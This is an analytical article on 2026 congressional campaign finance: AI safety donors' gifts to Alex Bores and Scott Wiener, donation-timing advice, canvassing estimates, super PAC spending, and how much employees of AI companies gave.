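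Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, told readers to give Bores the maximum first and then give Wiener $7,000 through another tracked link. He wrote this second appeal in less than 24 hours. Unlike the first, it had to account for Pelosi, who had not yet said whether she would retire. Neyman put the chance of her retiring at 60%, and Wiener's chance of winning at 45% if she retired and 10% if she stayed.

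Donors could give at once or wait for her decision. Neyman compared the two by asking how much good each would do relative to a launch-day gift to Bores. He scored an immediate gift to Wiener at 75%, made up of three parts:

- 58 points came from improving Wiener's chances of winning.
- 6 points came from making Pelosi slightly more likely to retire, since a well-funded challenger would mean a harder primary.
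- 11 points came from showing Wiener that AI safety supporters would stand by him after the fight over SB 1047.

The last of these depended on Wiener's team knowing who the donors were. Neyman thought legislators were less likely to take on such fights if they doubted that people who cared about the issue would support them afterwards.

Waiting, and giving to Wiener only if Pelosi retired, was worth 46% as much as a launch-day gift to Bores, plus 40% of the value of the donor's next-best use of the money. This beat giving to Wiener at once only if the next-best use was more than 72% as good as the Bores gift. Above 77%, donors should have skipped Wiener altogether. Donors who accepted Neyman's numbers therefore had reason to wait only if their next-best use fell between 72% and 77%. But Neyman was quite unsure of the numbers, and wrote that he was "kind of flying blind" on Pelosi's plans.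 If her chance of retiring was only 40%, waiting beat giving at once for anyone whose next-best use was more than 53% as good as the Bores gift.

Neyman later added that he had left out a downside. If Wiener won, the California Senate would lose him for 2027 and 2028, the last two years his term limit allowed. Neyman thought another omission almost offset this, because if Wiener lost, he would serve those two years there with closer ties to AI safety advocates.

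Some commenters on *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* had acted on both appeals, and one had given the maximum to each candidate. That donor found it plausible that money did more for Bores, but was more excited about Wiener, who was closer to home, had worked to get more housing built and seemed more likely to win. Neyman assured readers that he would not keep asking for money. He expected to recommend perhaps two or three more candidates this strongly in 2027 and 2028.

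### How did reporting deadlines change the advice?

Pelosi's retirement announcement removed the uncertainty that had made some people hold back, and Neyman posted a new appeal for Wiener that day. His next appeal, in December, was for Bores. Neyman believed that people judged a new candidate heavily on the first quarterly fundraising total, which would include gifts made through 31 December. He estimated that a gift in January would be only slightly more than half as effective as one in December.

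ActBlue takes a 4% fee, or $280 of a $7,000 donation, so Neyman suggested that anyone giving after launch day consider a bank transfer. By late December Neyman had stopped recommending this because transfers were so annoying to arrange that far fewer than 96% of the people who planned one completed it. The campaigns were losing more in abandoned gifts than they saved in fees.

After the 31 March deadline, Neyman cut his recommended gift to Bores to $3,500 and added a note dated 9 April to the original appeal so that new readers would not follow the old advice. He wrote that no more fundraising reports would appear before the vote. This was slightly wrong, because federal rules also require a report shortly before a primary, but that report would come out in June, when it could do little to attract endorsements.

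Neyman still advised giving Wiener $7,000, because the top-two system made a competitive November election likely. Someone Neyman trusted thought the second $3,500 was worth very slightly more than the first. But it was also riskier for donors, who would get nothing back if Wiener reached November and lost.

Asked how refunds worked, Neyman said that one losing campaign had contacted him about nine months after its primary, well past the 60-day limit. He suggested that Bores's donors set a reminder for September 2026 and contact the campaign if they had heard nothing by then.

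### From donating to canvassing

In the spring, supporters began asking for time as well as money. In an April update, Neyman directed volunteers to a sign-up form for the campaign, mainly for phone banking (calling voters from a list) or canvassing in person. A second form was for people willing to contact acquaintances in the district, and a third was for anyone who wanted to organise others to do so. The campaign also trained volunteers to use an app called Raise, which compared their phone contacts with a list of registered voters.

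Other writers also encouraged support for Bores. *Consider Supporting Alex Bores* urged readers to message friends in the district, hold parties where guests would message theirs, canvass and donate. It gave 13 June as the deadline for New Yorkers to register to vote in the primary. The author also offered T-shirts inviting strangers to ask about Bores.

Tom Smith wrote the fullest account by a volunteer shortly before the primary. Before working on the Bores campaign, Smith had been suspicious of electoral politics and of models that nobody ever had time to check. The table compares Smith's estimates with those Neyman published in April.

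| | Neyman, April 2026 | Smith, before the primary |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassing strangers | 5 to 10 hours per vote | 3 to 10 hours per vote |
| Contacting acquaintances | About 1 hour per vote | 2 to 4 votes in the first few hours |
| Donating $3,500 | About 5 votes | About 4 votes |

The two men's figures are close, but neither set was measured. When Smith asked canvassers how many people they had persuaded, they typically said about one an hour. He cut this to a third for a good canvasser and a tenth for a weaker one, to allow for voters who were being polite, voters who would have come round anyway and volunteers who remembered their results too favourably. The estimates for contacting friends are even less reliable. *Consider Supporting Alex Bores* quotes someone who claimed about 17 votes from 90 minutes of messages, but this person was counting warm replies from acquaintances, and nobody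 could check how many of them voted.

The volunteers' stories show more about what a conversation could do. A friend of Smith's met a woman who was put off by Bores's time at Palantir and Anthropic's support for him, both of which his opponents had publicised. After ten minutes of explaining, the friend thought her chance of voting for Bores had risen from 10% to 60%. Canvassers persuaded voters fastest by telling them that one of Trump's biggest donors was paying for a super PAC to attack Bores. That took about thirty seconds, and perhaps half a dozen people said they needed to hear nothing more. In most conversations, voters asked the same few basic questions, and many knew only a sentence or two about any candidate despite all the advertising.

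Canvassing was harder for people who came to it only because of AI. One first-time volunteer, who spent about a fifth of the year in New York, had studied the RAISE Act, but the people who stopped for long usually had a grievance about something else in local politics. The volunteer wished they had followed the city's news for several months and learned more about Bores's rivals. Their partner, who lived in the district, was better at canvassing. Another canvasser, by contrast, found that about nine in ten people were happy to talk about AI in depth. This canvasser was arranging to meet other effective altruists to train and compare notes on which issues came up.

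Smith also saw the campaign forgo spending that could have helped it. Its best volunteer spent an hour and a half a day getting to and from a distant parking space because the campaign would not pay for a nearer one, though it later fixed this. The campaign had only one version of its flyer and would not pay a designer for more. Smith thought that an extra $10 a head on snacks and cold water for a shift of twenty people would produce at least one more good hour of canvassing. At a third of a vote per hour, that is about $600 a vote, somewhat better than the $875 implied by Smith's estimate for donations. Smith used these examples to persuade donors sceptical of advertising that their $3,500 could still make a difference.

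Smith's largest claim was that 100 motivated people handing out flyers could raise Bores's chance of winning by 13 percentage points. Smith assumed that each person would work eight hours a day, every day for two weeks, and gain 0.3 votes an hour. That would total about 3,400 votes, and Smith counted every 1,000 votes as four points. But the campaign's volunteers worked shifts of two to four hours, sometimes in temperatures above 90°F (32°C). A hundred people working three hours every day for two weeks would gain about 1,260 votes at the same rate, or about 420 at the weaker canvasser's rate. Smith also valued each vote at nearly twice what Neyman's April figures imply. With three-hour shifts and Neyman's value per vote, the gain would be between one and three points, which is still a lot for 100 volunteers.

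### Who had reason not to give?

Neyman also described some imaginary donors for readers who disliked his formula for weighing a donation against a possible government job. He thought a technical researcher with a vague idea of moving to Washington should give, but one who was looking at particular federal jobs should not. A junior researcher at a nonpartisan think tank who might want a government post within a few years should hold back, unless they objected too strongly to the Trump administration to work for it. Someone who had given a Democrat $1,000 in 2022 had already taken on much of the career risk and could probably give again.

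Neyman advised people in federal policy roles to wait for Pelosi to retire before giving to Wiener, even if they had already given to Bores, because backing a challenger to such a powerful incumbent could hurt them.

Small gifts came out worst in these calculations. An earlier post, *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, warned that people had accidentally ruled themselves out of AI policy jobs with donations of less than $10. Candidate committees need not name small donors, but ActBlue reports the donations it passes on, so even gifts this small can be public. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), which appeared on the EA Forum 37 minutes before the Bores appeal, advised readers against political giving if they planned to give less than $500 in a year. Zach Stein-Perlman, who shared the post there but did not write it, suggested that people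 who had not previously given to Democrats consider giving either nothing or more than $1,000. Such advice would push AI safety donors towards large gifts, regardless of what they could comfortably afford.

Not everyone accepted the caution. The EA Forum commenter who had played down the risk also argued that a gift to Bores would be easy to defend in an interview, since the donor could say he was one of the few politicians taking existential risk from AI seriously. The commenter thought people overestimated how likely they were to move into government, especially in the next three years. On LessWrong, a reader of *Considerations around career costs of political donations* suggested doing the opposite, giving freely and defending one's views in public. These replies are reasonable for people who will never apply for a federal job, but they help applicants less, because a recruiter who screens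 out Democratic donors may never ask for an explanation.

### How much of this was coordinated?

The giving involved some planning. Neyman had met Bores and drafted at least part of his appeal before the launch, and others had commented on it. The donation page for AI safety supporters was ready on the first day, which suggests the campaign expected them. Neyman also knew of political opportunities he would not describe publicly because they were "sensitive", and invited people who could give hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to write to him privately. In April he offered more detailed recommendations to anyone who filled out a form.

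Nobody seems to have been able to direct the donors. The EA Forum post *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* included a note that Neyman was speaking for himself, not for effective altruism as a whole. Smith recalled that the AI safety community was "shockingly skeptical" about donating at first. Many people who had refused on launch day were keen to give by June, when, by Smith's estimate, a donation gained less than a fifth as many votes. These donors waited until others had made giving look sensible, whereas a well-organised bloc would have given early.

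Some donors were new to campaign finance. One reader commented on Neyman's April update to propose that the political arm of Coefficient Giving donate $1 million to Bores, and another explained that this was illegal and that the money could go only to a super PAC.

Employers may also have directed the donations, since so many of the donors worked at the same few companies. Anthropic told Transformer that its employees "make their own political donations as private citizens". The company would say this in any case, and its staff and leaders supported the same side, so their donations alone cannot show whether it influenced them. OpenAI is a better test because its staff and leaders supported different sides. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), which examined federal filings up to June 2026 for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, found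 that OpenAI employees had given heavily to Wiener, although the company's leaders had publicly opposed SB 1047. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was meanwhile helping to fund the super PAC network that was attacking Bores. OpenAI's management is therefore unlikely to have persuaded its staff to support the two candidates.

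## How much went through the candidates' own committees, and how much through super PACs?

Super PACs and other outside groups spent far more on Bores and Wiener, the two candidates AI safety donors mainly supported, than their own committees did. In Manhattan, AI-related groups spent about $19.3 million supporting Bores, whose committee had raised about $2.9 million by the spring. In San Francisco, Wiener's committee raised about $5.7 million, and outside groups spent at least twice that on his side.

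| | Bores | Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| Committee receipts in 2025 | $2.24 million | $2.79 million |
| Committee spending in 2025 | $0.19 million | $0.51 million |
| Committee receipts, latest total | $2.87 million (spring 2026) | $5.7 million (29 October 2026) |
| Committee spending, latest total | $0.49 million (spring 2026) | About $3.3 million (30 June 2026) |
| Outside money for the candidate | $19.26 million (to the 23 June primary) | At least $12 million (24 November 2026) |
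| Outside money against the candidate or for the main rival | $8.15 million against Bores, about $10 million for Lasher (to the primary) | At least $2 million for Chan (24 November 2026) |

### What the committees raised

Bores and Wiener finished 2025 in similar financial positions. An FEC table of House campaigns (2026) shows that Wiener's committee took in $2,785,939 that year, all but about $42,500 of it from individuals, and spent $511,574. *Fundraising in New York's 12th Congressional District*, a page from the financial data company Quiver Quantitative, shows that Bores took in $2,236,329 in his first quarter and had $2,045,308 left, so he had spent about $191,000. Schlossberg raised half as much as Bores in the same quarter, and Lasher less than a third as much.

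By the spring, the lawyer George Conway, who entered the race later, had passed Bores in fundraising, with $3.2 million to Bores's $2.87 million. Bores had spent less than $500,000 and had about $2.4 million in the bank, although some of that was general-election money he could not use in the June primary.

Wiener's campaign lasted longer, so his committee had more time to raise money. It had raised over $4.5 million by the end of June and had just over $1.2 million left, according to JNS's *Commanding fundraising lead for Scott Wiener in race to succeed Pelosi*. It had spent about $3.3 million, most of it in the months before the June primary. Chan raised more than Wiener from July to September, according to *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* (Gilman and Zhou, 2026). The two entered the last weeks with the same amount of cash, even though Wiener had raised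 $3 million more overall. By 29 October his total was $5.7 million, more than twice Chan's, according to *The Astroturf Network's Choice*, a critical article from The Phoenix Project, a group that tracks wealthy donors in San Francisco politics.

Candidates may put unlimited amounts of their own money into their campaigns, so a large committee total does not always mean that a candidate has many donors. Saikat Chakrabarti, a former technology executive who ran against Wiener and Chan in the June primary, had put in $9.9 million by late May, according to Mission Local. Wiener had raised $3.9 million from all sources by then. Chakrabarti did not advance to the November election.

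### Where did Manhattan's $27.4 million come from?

The usual figure for AI-related spending in Bores's race is $27 million. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a news digest citing FEC data, gives $27.41 million, of which $19.26 million supported Bores and $8.15 million opposed him. Filings from shortly before the primary show which groups were spending. The first column of figures below comes from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and the second from later federal filings.

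| Group | Position on Bores | Around the end of May | Around 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | $3.01 million | $6.00 million |
| You Can Push Back | For | $1.90 million | $1.92 million |
| Dream NYC | For | $0.58 million | $1.84 million |
| Think Big | Against | $4.17 million | $7.07 million |

Jobs and Democracy PAC, the super PAC in the Public First network that backs Democrats, was the largest spender on Bores's side. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that the PAC received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit Public First Action and $3.3 million from the network's bipartisan super PAC, Public First PAC, between April and June. It had about $1.3 million left at the end of June, so it spent roughly $12 million that quarter, much of it on Bores.

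Dream NYC supported only Bores. Its first $50,000 came from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, according to Transformer. By mid-June it had reported about $1.2 million in contributions, all from individuals. Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC that also favoured strict AI rules, was founded by Democratic organisers with support from technology workers. It had just under $400,000 in cash at the end of June. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged $3.5 million to help Bores, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, Associated Press, 2026).

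Think Big got its money from Leading the Future, which gave it $10 million between April and June alone. The network could have spent much more against Bores. Axios found that Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, almost four times what Think Big had spent on the race.

Think Big spent most of its money earlier than the groups supporting Bores did. It had spent almost 90% of its total by 12 June. The pro-Bores groups had reported about $9.8 million by then and $19.3 million in the end, with roughly half of it spent in the last eleven days. Filings in early June therefore showed a fairly even contest, but by the time of the vote Bores's supporters had outspent Think Big by more than two to one.

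That ratio leaves out the money for Lasher, Bores's main opponent. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, contributed $10 million to support Lasher, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Almost all of it must have gone to an outside group, because Bloomberg could give Lasher's campaign no more than $7,000. Bloomberg's money was not part of the fight over AI, but adding it to Think Big's spending gives about $18.2 million, almost as much as the $19.3 million that AI groups spent for Bores.

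The race also took up a large share of all AI-related election spending. Rogelberg cites Transformer's count, which found that groups favouring AI safety spent nearly $28 million and groups favouring lighter rules spent $22 million across 35 elections up to late June. About two-thirds of the safety groups' money and more than a third of the other groups' money went to this primary.

### Why do the published totals differ?

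Articles about the Manhattan race give quite different totals for AI spending, mainly because the counts were made on different dates. Six days before the vote, Brown and colleagues reported $7.6 million against Bores and more than $10 million for him, together about $10 million less than the final total. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* gave similar figures just before election day, while Nguyen (2026), in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*, had the higher total by the day of the vote. In the last weeks of a race, super PACs must report most spending within 24 hours, so a total can change by hundreds of thousands of dollars overnight.

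Larsen's $3.5 million was a pledge when the Associated Press reported it, so adding it to a group's reported spending may count the same money twice. Anyone compiling a total also has to decide which groups to include. By mid-June, outside groups had spent about $2 million against Lasher, which helped Bores without supporting him by name. Adding either that money or the $2.9 million that Bores's own committee had raised would bring a $27.4 million total close to $30 million.

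Inconsistent names in the filings can cause small errors. Jobs and Democracy PAC entered most of its spending under "Bores" but one digital advertising purchase of $298,835 under "Bores, Alexander". A program that treats these as two people will miss the second entry.

Apart from the date, none of these differences changes the general picture, but because of them, a gap of a million or two dollars between articles may mean little.

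### Did Anthropic pay for the campaign?

The record does not support Rogelberg's headline, which described the race as a war between Anthropic and OpenAI, or the article's opening claim that two AI companies had spent $27 million on it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave to Leading the Future as an individual. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action early in 2026, but says it did not allow the group to use the money to influence federal elections.

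That restriction became public only after months of reporting by Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer that assumed the money would pay for campaigning. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had previously mentioned it. Transformer asked Anthropic whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. In Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, a company spokesperson described the gift as support for educating the public about AI policy.

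Restricted money can still buy advertising that mentions politicians. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Such advertisements do not tell anyone how to vote, so they may count as education rather than political activity.

The gift could also have helped the group's election work indirectly. If Public First Action can pay for its educational work with Anthropic's $20 million, it can save its other donations for campaigns. More educational spending could also raise the amount it may legally spend on politics. The group is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which may take part in elections as long as this is not its main activity. Lawyers have usually taken this to mean that political work must make up less than half of its spending. Brad Carson, who leads the group, told the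 New York Times that it had raised nearly $50 million, according to Transformer. If that total includes Anthropic's $20 million, other donors gave nearly $30 million.

If the nonprofit raised all $50 million, it could spend up to about half of that, $25 million, on elections. Without Anthropic's $20 million, the limit would be about $15 million. Anthropic's gift could have raised the limit by $10 million, even though none of that gift could go to a campaign. This calculation is uncertain because Carson's spokesperson would not say whether the $50 million included money held by the super PACs and because, according to Transformer, the true limit might be well below half.

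It is harder to establish who funded the nearly $10 million that Public First Action passed to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The super PAC must disclose that the money came from the nonprofit, but the nonprofit generally does not have to name its own donors. The donors to Public First PAC, a smaller source, are easier to trace. It raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed on nearly all of it. Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. People who work at Anthropic helped pay for the campaign for Bores, and some became rich enough to do so because of the company's success. Their gifts are different from spending by Anthropic itself, just as Brockman's gifts are different from spending by OpenAI.

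The earlier misunderstanding probably helped Public First. Politicians who believed that a fast-growing company backed the network had reason to expect many more millions. Transformer argued that this made Public First look like a match for Leading the Future before its own super PACs had spent even $4 million. By the June primary they had spent several times that amount, so in Manhattan the network did not prove to be the "paper tiger" Transformer had suggested it might be.

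### Outside money in San Francisco

Wiener's support came from a wider mix of interests. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, counted at least $18 million spent to back Wiener and $5 million to back Chan. Wiener's committee had raised $5.7 million, which leaves at least $12 million from outside groups.

Much of this money had little to do with AI. The super PAC Abundant Future had received $4,934,101 by August, according to the FEC's *Abundant Future* page. Its early donors included Larsen, who gave $100,000, and the venture capitalist Garry Tan, who gave $25,000. The Intercept's *This California Congressional Hopeful Opposes a Billionaire Tax* (2026) linked their support to Wiener's work to get more housing built and his opposition to new taxes on the wealthy. Larsen also favours AI regulation, but Tan was among the technology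 figures angered by one of Wiener's AI bills. Abundant Future spent part of its money against Chakrabarti in the primary, including $136,000 by late April, according to CalMatters' *Direct Contributions to Candidates* (2026). In August it reported spending another $126,054 on a mailing in Wiener's race (FEC, 2026).

The clearest AI money came late in the campaign. On 13 October, Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, relayed a report by the Washington outlet Punchbowl News that Public First Action had put another $3 million behind Wiener. The word "gift" in the headline is misleading, because the group could not legally give the money to Wiener's committee. By Anthropic's account of its restriction, the company's own donation could not have paid for this support. The $3 million was about as much as Chan's committee had raised in the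 whole campaign.

A smaller super PAC, Families for an Affordable SF, spent over $260,000 for Wiener by the end of March. These three groups' sums come to about $8 million, so the rest must have come from other groups or later spending. The AI safety money that can be traced through filings and news reports was a much smaller part of the outside support for Wiener than for Bores.

### What can a committee buy that a super PAC cannot?

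Neyman valued a super PAC dollar at only a quarter of an early campaign dollar. One reason to discount it is that a campaign controls its own staff and message. Another, according to Transformer, is that super PACs spend a significant part of their budgets on high salaries for their own employees. Steinhauser, the political strategist, told Transformer that candidates typically want their own campaigns fully funded first, and would then welcome $2 million to $4 million from a friendly super PAC that kept to the campaign's message. Bores's funding was close to the reverse, with about $3 million in his committee and more than six times as much from groups he could not direct.

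Outside spending can also help the other side. Leading the Future's attacks on Bores encouraged wealthy people to spend millions defending him, while Public First's help let his rivals say that he depended on billionaires. Gifts of $3,500 from AI researchers might attract the same criticism if enough of them gave, but they would be harder to use in an attack ad than a $10 million transfer.

The argument about control has been weaker since 2024, when the FEC began allowing campaigns and super PACs to plan canvassing together. Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener's super PAC is a dark-money mess* reported that Wiener's campaign and Families for an Affordable SF paid some of the same people and planned their canvassing strategy together. When a super PAC pays for canvassing that the campaign might otherwise have paid for itself, a dollar given to the super PAC may be worth nearly as much as one given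 to the candidate. Campaigns and super PACs still cannot coordinate on most advertising, which is what the super PACs in Manhattan spent their money on.

Candidates also pay less for some advertising. Federal law requires television and radio stations to offer candidates their lowest rate for a given type of slot during the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. Super PACs have no such right and may have to pay far more when several groups want the same slots. But the discount does not cover online advertising or mailings, which made up most of what Jobs and Democracy PAC bought. Of the roughly $4.3 million it reported spending on Bores between late April and 12 June, about $2.1 million went on digital advertising, $1.6 million on television and $550,000 on mailings.

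Television was therefore about 37% of the total. If the super PAC paid twice as much as Bores for the same television time and the same price for everything else, its average dollar would buy about 82% as much as one of his. If it paid three times as much for television, the figure would be 75%. Advertising rates alone cannot explain Neyman's assumption that a super PAC dollar is worth a quarter of a campaign dollar. Most of the difference would have to come from better decisions by the campaign and from early fundraising's effect on endorsers.

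Almost all of that last effect comes from committee money. A union or club deciding in January whether to endorse Bores could see that he had raised twice as much as his nearest rival in the previous quarter, but it could not see the super PAC money, most of which came in May and June. But City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine, found that only a small part of Bores's money came from Manhattan, so a local group might reasonably have treated the total as weak evidence that he could win there. A large super PAC cheque would have been even weaker evidence of support among voters, since one person can write it.

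### How much does the difference in size matter?

Super PACs had much more money than the candidates' own committees. For Bores, they spent $19.26 million, 6.7 times what his committee had raised by the spring. All AI-related spending in the race, for and against him, was 9.5 times his committee's total. These ratios are somewhat too high because his committee kept raising money until the primary. If it eventually raised $4 million, the first ratio would fall to 4.8. To raise $19.26 million through his committee, Bores would have needed about 5,500 people to give the $3,500 maximum for the primary.

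Wiener's ratio was lower. Outside groups spent between 2.2 and 3.2 times what his committee raised. The higher figure assumes that the whole $18 million came from them.

Neyman's guess is that a super PAC dollar is worth a quarter of a campaign dollar. If that is roughly right, super PACs mattered more than the candidate's own committee for Bores, but not for Wiener. The super PACs' $19.26 million for Bores would be worth about $4.8 million of campaign money, more than his committee had. His committee's money would have mattered more only if a super PAC dollar was worth less than about 15 cents. In San Francisco, $12 million of outside money would be worth $3 million, and the full $18 million would be worth $4.5 million, both less than the $5.7 million that Wiener raised himself.

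## Who gave to the campaigns, and was it small-dollar money?

Neither Bores nor Wiener depended on small-dollar donors, who give $200 or less in total. Gifts of more than $3,000 made up about 87% of what Wiener raised from individuals by the end of 2025, so small donors gave at most about 13%. Less direct evidence suggests the same of Bores. Employees of five large technology companies, including Anthropic, gave about an eighth of his money, and almost all of the money from Anthropic's employees came in gifts at the legal limit.

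### How large were the gifts?

The figure for Wiener combines two counts. Mission Local (2026) found that his campaign received over 800 contributions of more than $3,000 between 2023, when he began raising money for a future run, and the end of 2025. Those gifts total at least $2.4 million. The FEC's table of House campaigns shows $2,743,399 from individuals. The table covers only 2025, but its total appears to include the earlier gifts. The committee's receipts that year minus its spending exactly equal its year-end balance, so it must have started the year with nothing.

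That leaves at most about $343,000 for everyone else, including people who gave $500 or $1,000, so the small-dollar share was probably well below 13%. The 87% may be too high, because 800 gifts of $3,500 would total $2.8 million, more than Wiener had raised from individuals. Either many of the gifts were somewhat smaller or Mission Local counted some of them twice. If a tenth were duplicates, the 87% would fall to 79%.

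Gifts of this size were at or near the limit for one election. Someone who gives $7,000 makes two contributions of $3,500, so the 800 gifts came from 400 to 800 people. Wiener's campaign reported 3,371 donors by the end of March 2026. Judging by the averages, his rivals in the June primary had quite different supporters.

| Candidate | Raised from donors by 31 March 2026 | Number of donors | Average per donor |
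|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | $3.43 million | 3,371 | About $1,000 |
| Chan | About $410,000 | Over 2,000 | About $200 |
| Chakrabarti | About $360,000 | About 9,000 | About $40 |

Chakrabarti had by far the most small donors, but they gave only about 7% of his campaign's money. He supplied $4.8 million of the $5.2 million himself. The day before the quarterly deadline, his campaign manager emailed supporters asking them to "chip in $1" to show reporters how many people were behind him. Requests like this can increase a campaign's donor count without raising much money, so the count alone shows little about who is funding the campaign.

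Wiener's campaign told Mission Local that it gained over 2,000 new donors between April and June. It raised roughly $1 million in those months, so the new donors gave at most about $500 each on average, even if all the money came from them. Some of them gave in response to a video of protesters following and berating Wiener over Gaza at San Francisco's Trans March. GrowSF's *Wiener Fundraising Surges After Attack* (2026), a post by a local political group citing The San Francisco Standard, put the proceeds at $127,600 from about 1,090 contributions in four days, an average of $117. This was the clearest surge of grassroots money in Wiener's campaign, and it was unrelated to AI. It made up less than 3% of the $4.5 million he had raised by the end of June.

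For Bores, the best evidence is the number of larger donors. Campaign Finance Dashboard, an unsigned site that compiles FEC data, shows that 1,142 people had each given him more than $200 by the spring, when he had raised $2,873,154. According to JStreetPAC's endorsement page, *Alex Bores*, he did not accept contributions from political action committees (PACs), so almost all of this came from individuals. Lasher had 1,144 larger donors but had raised about $800,000 less. Campaign Finance Dashboard's *Micah Charles Lasher* puts the small-dollar share of his money at 3.2%, so his larger donors gave an average of about $1,750 each.

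If Bores's small-dollar share was also 3.2%, his larger donors gave about $2,400 each on average. Cait Conley, a Democrat running in a closely contested House district north of New York City, got nearly 20% of her money in small contributions, according to CAWP, a research centre on women in politics at Rutgers University. If Bores had matched her share, his larger donors would still have averaged about $2,000. Small donors would have had to supply 30% of his money to bring that average down to Lasher's. This is possible, since attacks by a rich super PAC can prompt people to send $25. But the appeals to AI safety donors were for $7,000, and some advice from the same community discouraged small gifts.

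### What did AI company employees give?

Transformer, a publication that covers AI and politics, counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees, totaling over $880,000, in FEC data up to the end of March 2026. The money went to many campaigns. The median gift was $3,500, the limit for one election. The median donor gave $6,500 in total, but the average was over $12,500 because a few people gave to many candidates. The three biggest donors gave about $285,000 between them. OpenAI employees made 162 donations totaling over $300,000. Their average gift was about $1,900, compared with $2,900 at Anthropic.

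Transformer disclosed that its main funder is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose employees are among the donors the article describes. The article was sympathetic to the donors and suggested that their gifts could be AI safety's "secret weapon" in the midterms. Transformer's funding is a reason to be careful with that judgment, but the totals come from public filings and roughly agree with Mission Local's separate count.

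About a third of the $880,000 donated by Anthropic employees had gone to Bores and Wiener. Later counts are higher and allow a comparison with Rutinel.

| Employer | Bores | Wiener | Rutinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $263,000 | $202,199 | $191,863 |
| OpenAI | $86,000 | $93,000 | Not reported |
| Google | $73,800 | $80,151 | $41,750 |

The Anthropic row comes from *Anthropic*, a page in Transformer's online tracker of campaign money, and the Google row comes from Transformer's page on Google. Mission Local counted the OpenAI gifts in filings up to June. In the earlier filings, Microsoft employees had given Bores $23,000 and Meta employees had given him $16,250.

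About 47 Anthropic employees gave to Bores. Nearly two-thirds of them gave the full $7,000. Almost everyone else gave $3,500, the maximum for one election, and only three people gave less. More than 98% of the group's money therefore came from people who gave at least $3,500. At least 24 Anthropic employees gave Wiener $7,000 each, which made up 83% of the money he received from the company's employees.

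Anthropic employees gave Rutinel almost as much as they gave Wiener, which is surprising because algorithmic discrimination is a lower priority for most AI safety donors. At the end of March, Bores and Wiener were the top two recipients, and Wiener had received a little over $110,000, so Rutinel must have received less than that. At least $80,000 or so of his total probably arrived after March. Many of his donors had also given to Bores, Wiener or both, which suggests that one network of donors was adding a third candidate.

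### Why do the employee totals differ?

Sources put Anthropic employees' gifts to Bores at $186,000, $254,000 or $263,000, mostly because they counted at different dates. The lowest figure, from Transformer's page on the Manhattan primary, covers 56 contributions in filings up to the end of March. The highest, from a later Transformer page, covers 80, so the later filings added 24 contributions worth $77,000. Mission Local's $254,000 covers filings up to June and includes 45 donors, about two fewer than Transformer's later page. Two more donors would easily explain the $9,000 gap between Mission Local's figure and the highest one.

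Both outlets rely on what donors write in the "employer" box on a donation form. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that a program collects new filings every six hours and groups different versions of a company's name. The program also traces each gift through intermediaries such as ActBlue to the candidate who received it. When a campaign amends a report, the new version replaces the old one, so a total can fall.

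The program cannot correct errors in the forms. Transformer found $17,500 in donations, about 6% of the OpenAI total, from someone who was listed as an OpenAI employee but had left for Anthropic in 2024. The Google totals may also count some gifts twice. Transformer's page lists one Google employee as giving Bores $14,000, twice the legal maximum, probably because the same gifts appear twice in the data. Wiener's list has two $7,000 entries under nearly identical names. If both are duplicates, Google's totals for the two candidates are each about 9% too high.

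Donations are even harder to classify when an employer has several divisions. Mission Local found that four employees of DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had given Wiener about $19,000. Transformer's figure of $80,151 covers people who listed Google as their employer, many of whom may have nothing to do with AI. But a count of DeepMind staff would miss any DeepMind researcher who wrote "Google" on the form.

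Gifts below the $200 disclosure threshold are missing too. Including them would barely change the totals but could greatly lower the median gift. If 300 Anthropic employees each gave $50, the total would rise by only $15,000, but the median would fall far below $3,500. Transformer's median therefore describes only the gifts that campaigns had to itemise, and does not show that Anthropic employees in general gave thousands of dollars.

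Headline totals can also combine gifts to candidates with gifts to super PACs. An early version of Transformer's *OpenAI* page showed $12.6 million in "employee donations to federal candidates", but $12.5 million of that was a single gift from Brockman to the super PAC Leading the Future. Bores and Wiener had together received about $103,000.

### What share of the money came from AI companies?

By the end of March, employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had given Bores about $357,000, or 12.4% of the $2.87 million his committee had raised. Anthropic employees alone gave 6.5%.

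The share hardly changed before the primary. Prediction Edge, a site that republishes FEC totals, put Bores's receipts at $3.7 million shortly before the vote. Employees had given about $462,000, or 12.5% of that, based on the later figures for Anthropic and OpenAI and the same figures as before for the other companies.

Wiener depended less on these donors. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given him about $375,000, or 8% of the $4.5 million JNS reported he had raised by the end of June. Anthropic employees gave a little over half of the $375,000.

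These percentages measure gifts from certain companies' employees, not the amount given by people worried about AI risk. Some technology workers have other reasons to give. Many technology workers live in Wiener's district, and his work on housing had won him supporters long before SB 1047. Google employees also made 46 contributions to a Democratic Senate campaign in Michigan, slightly more than the 44 they made to Wiener.

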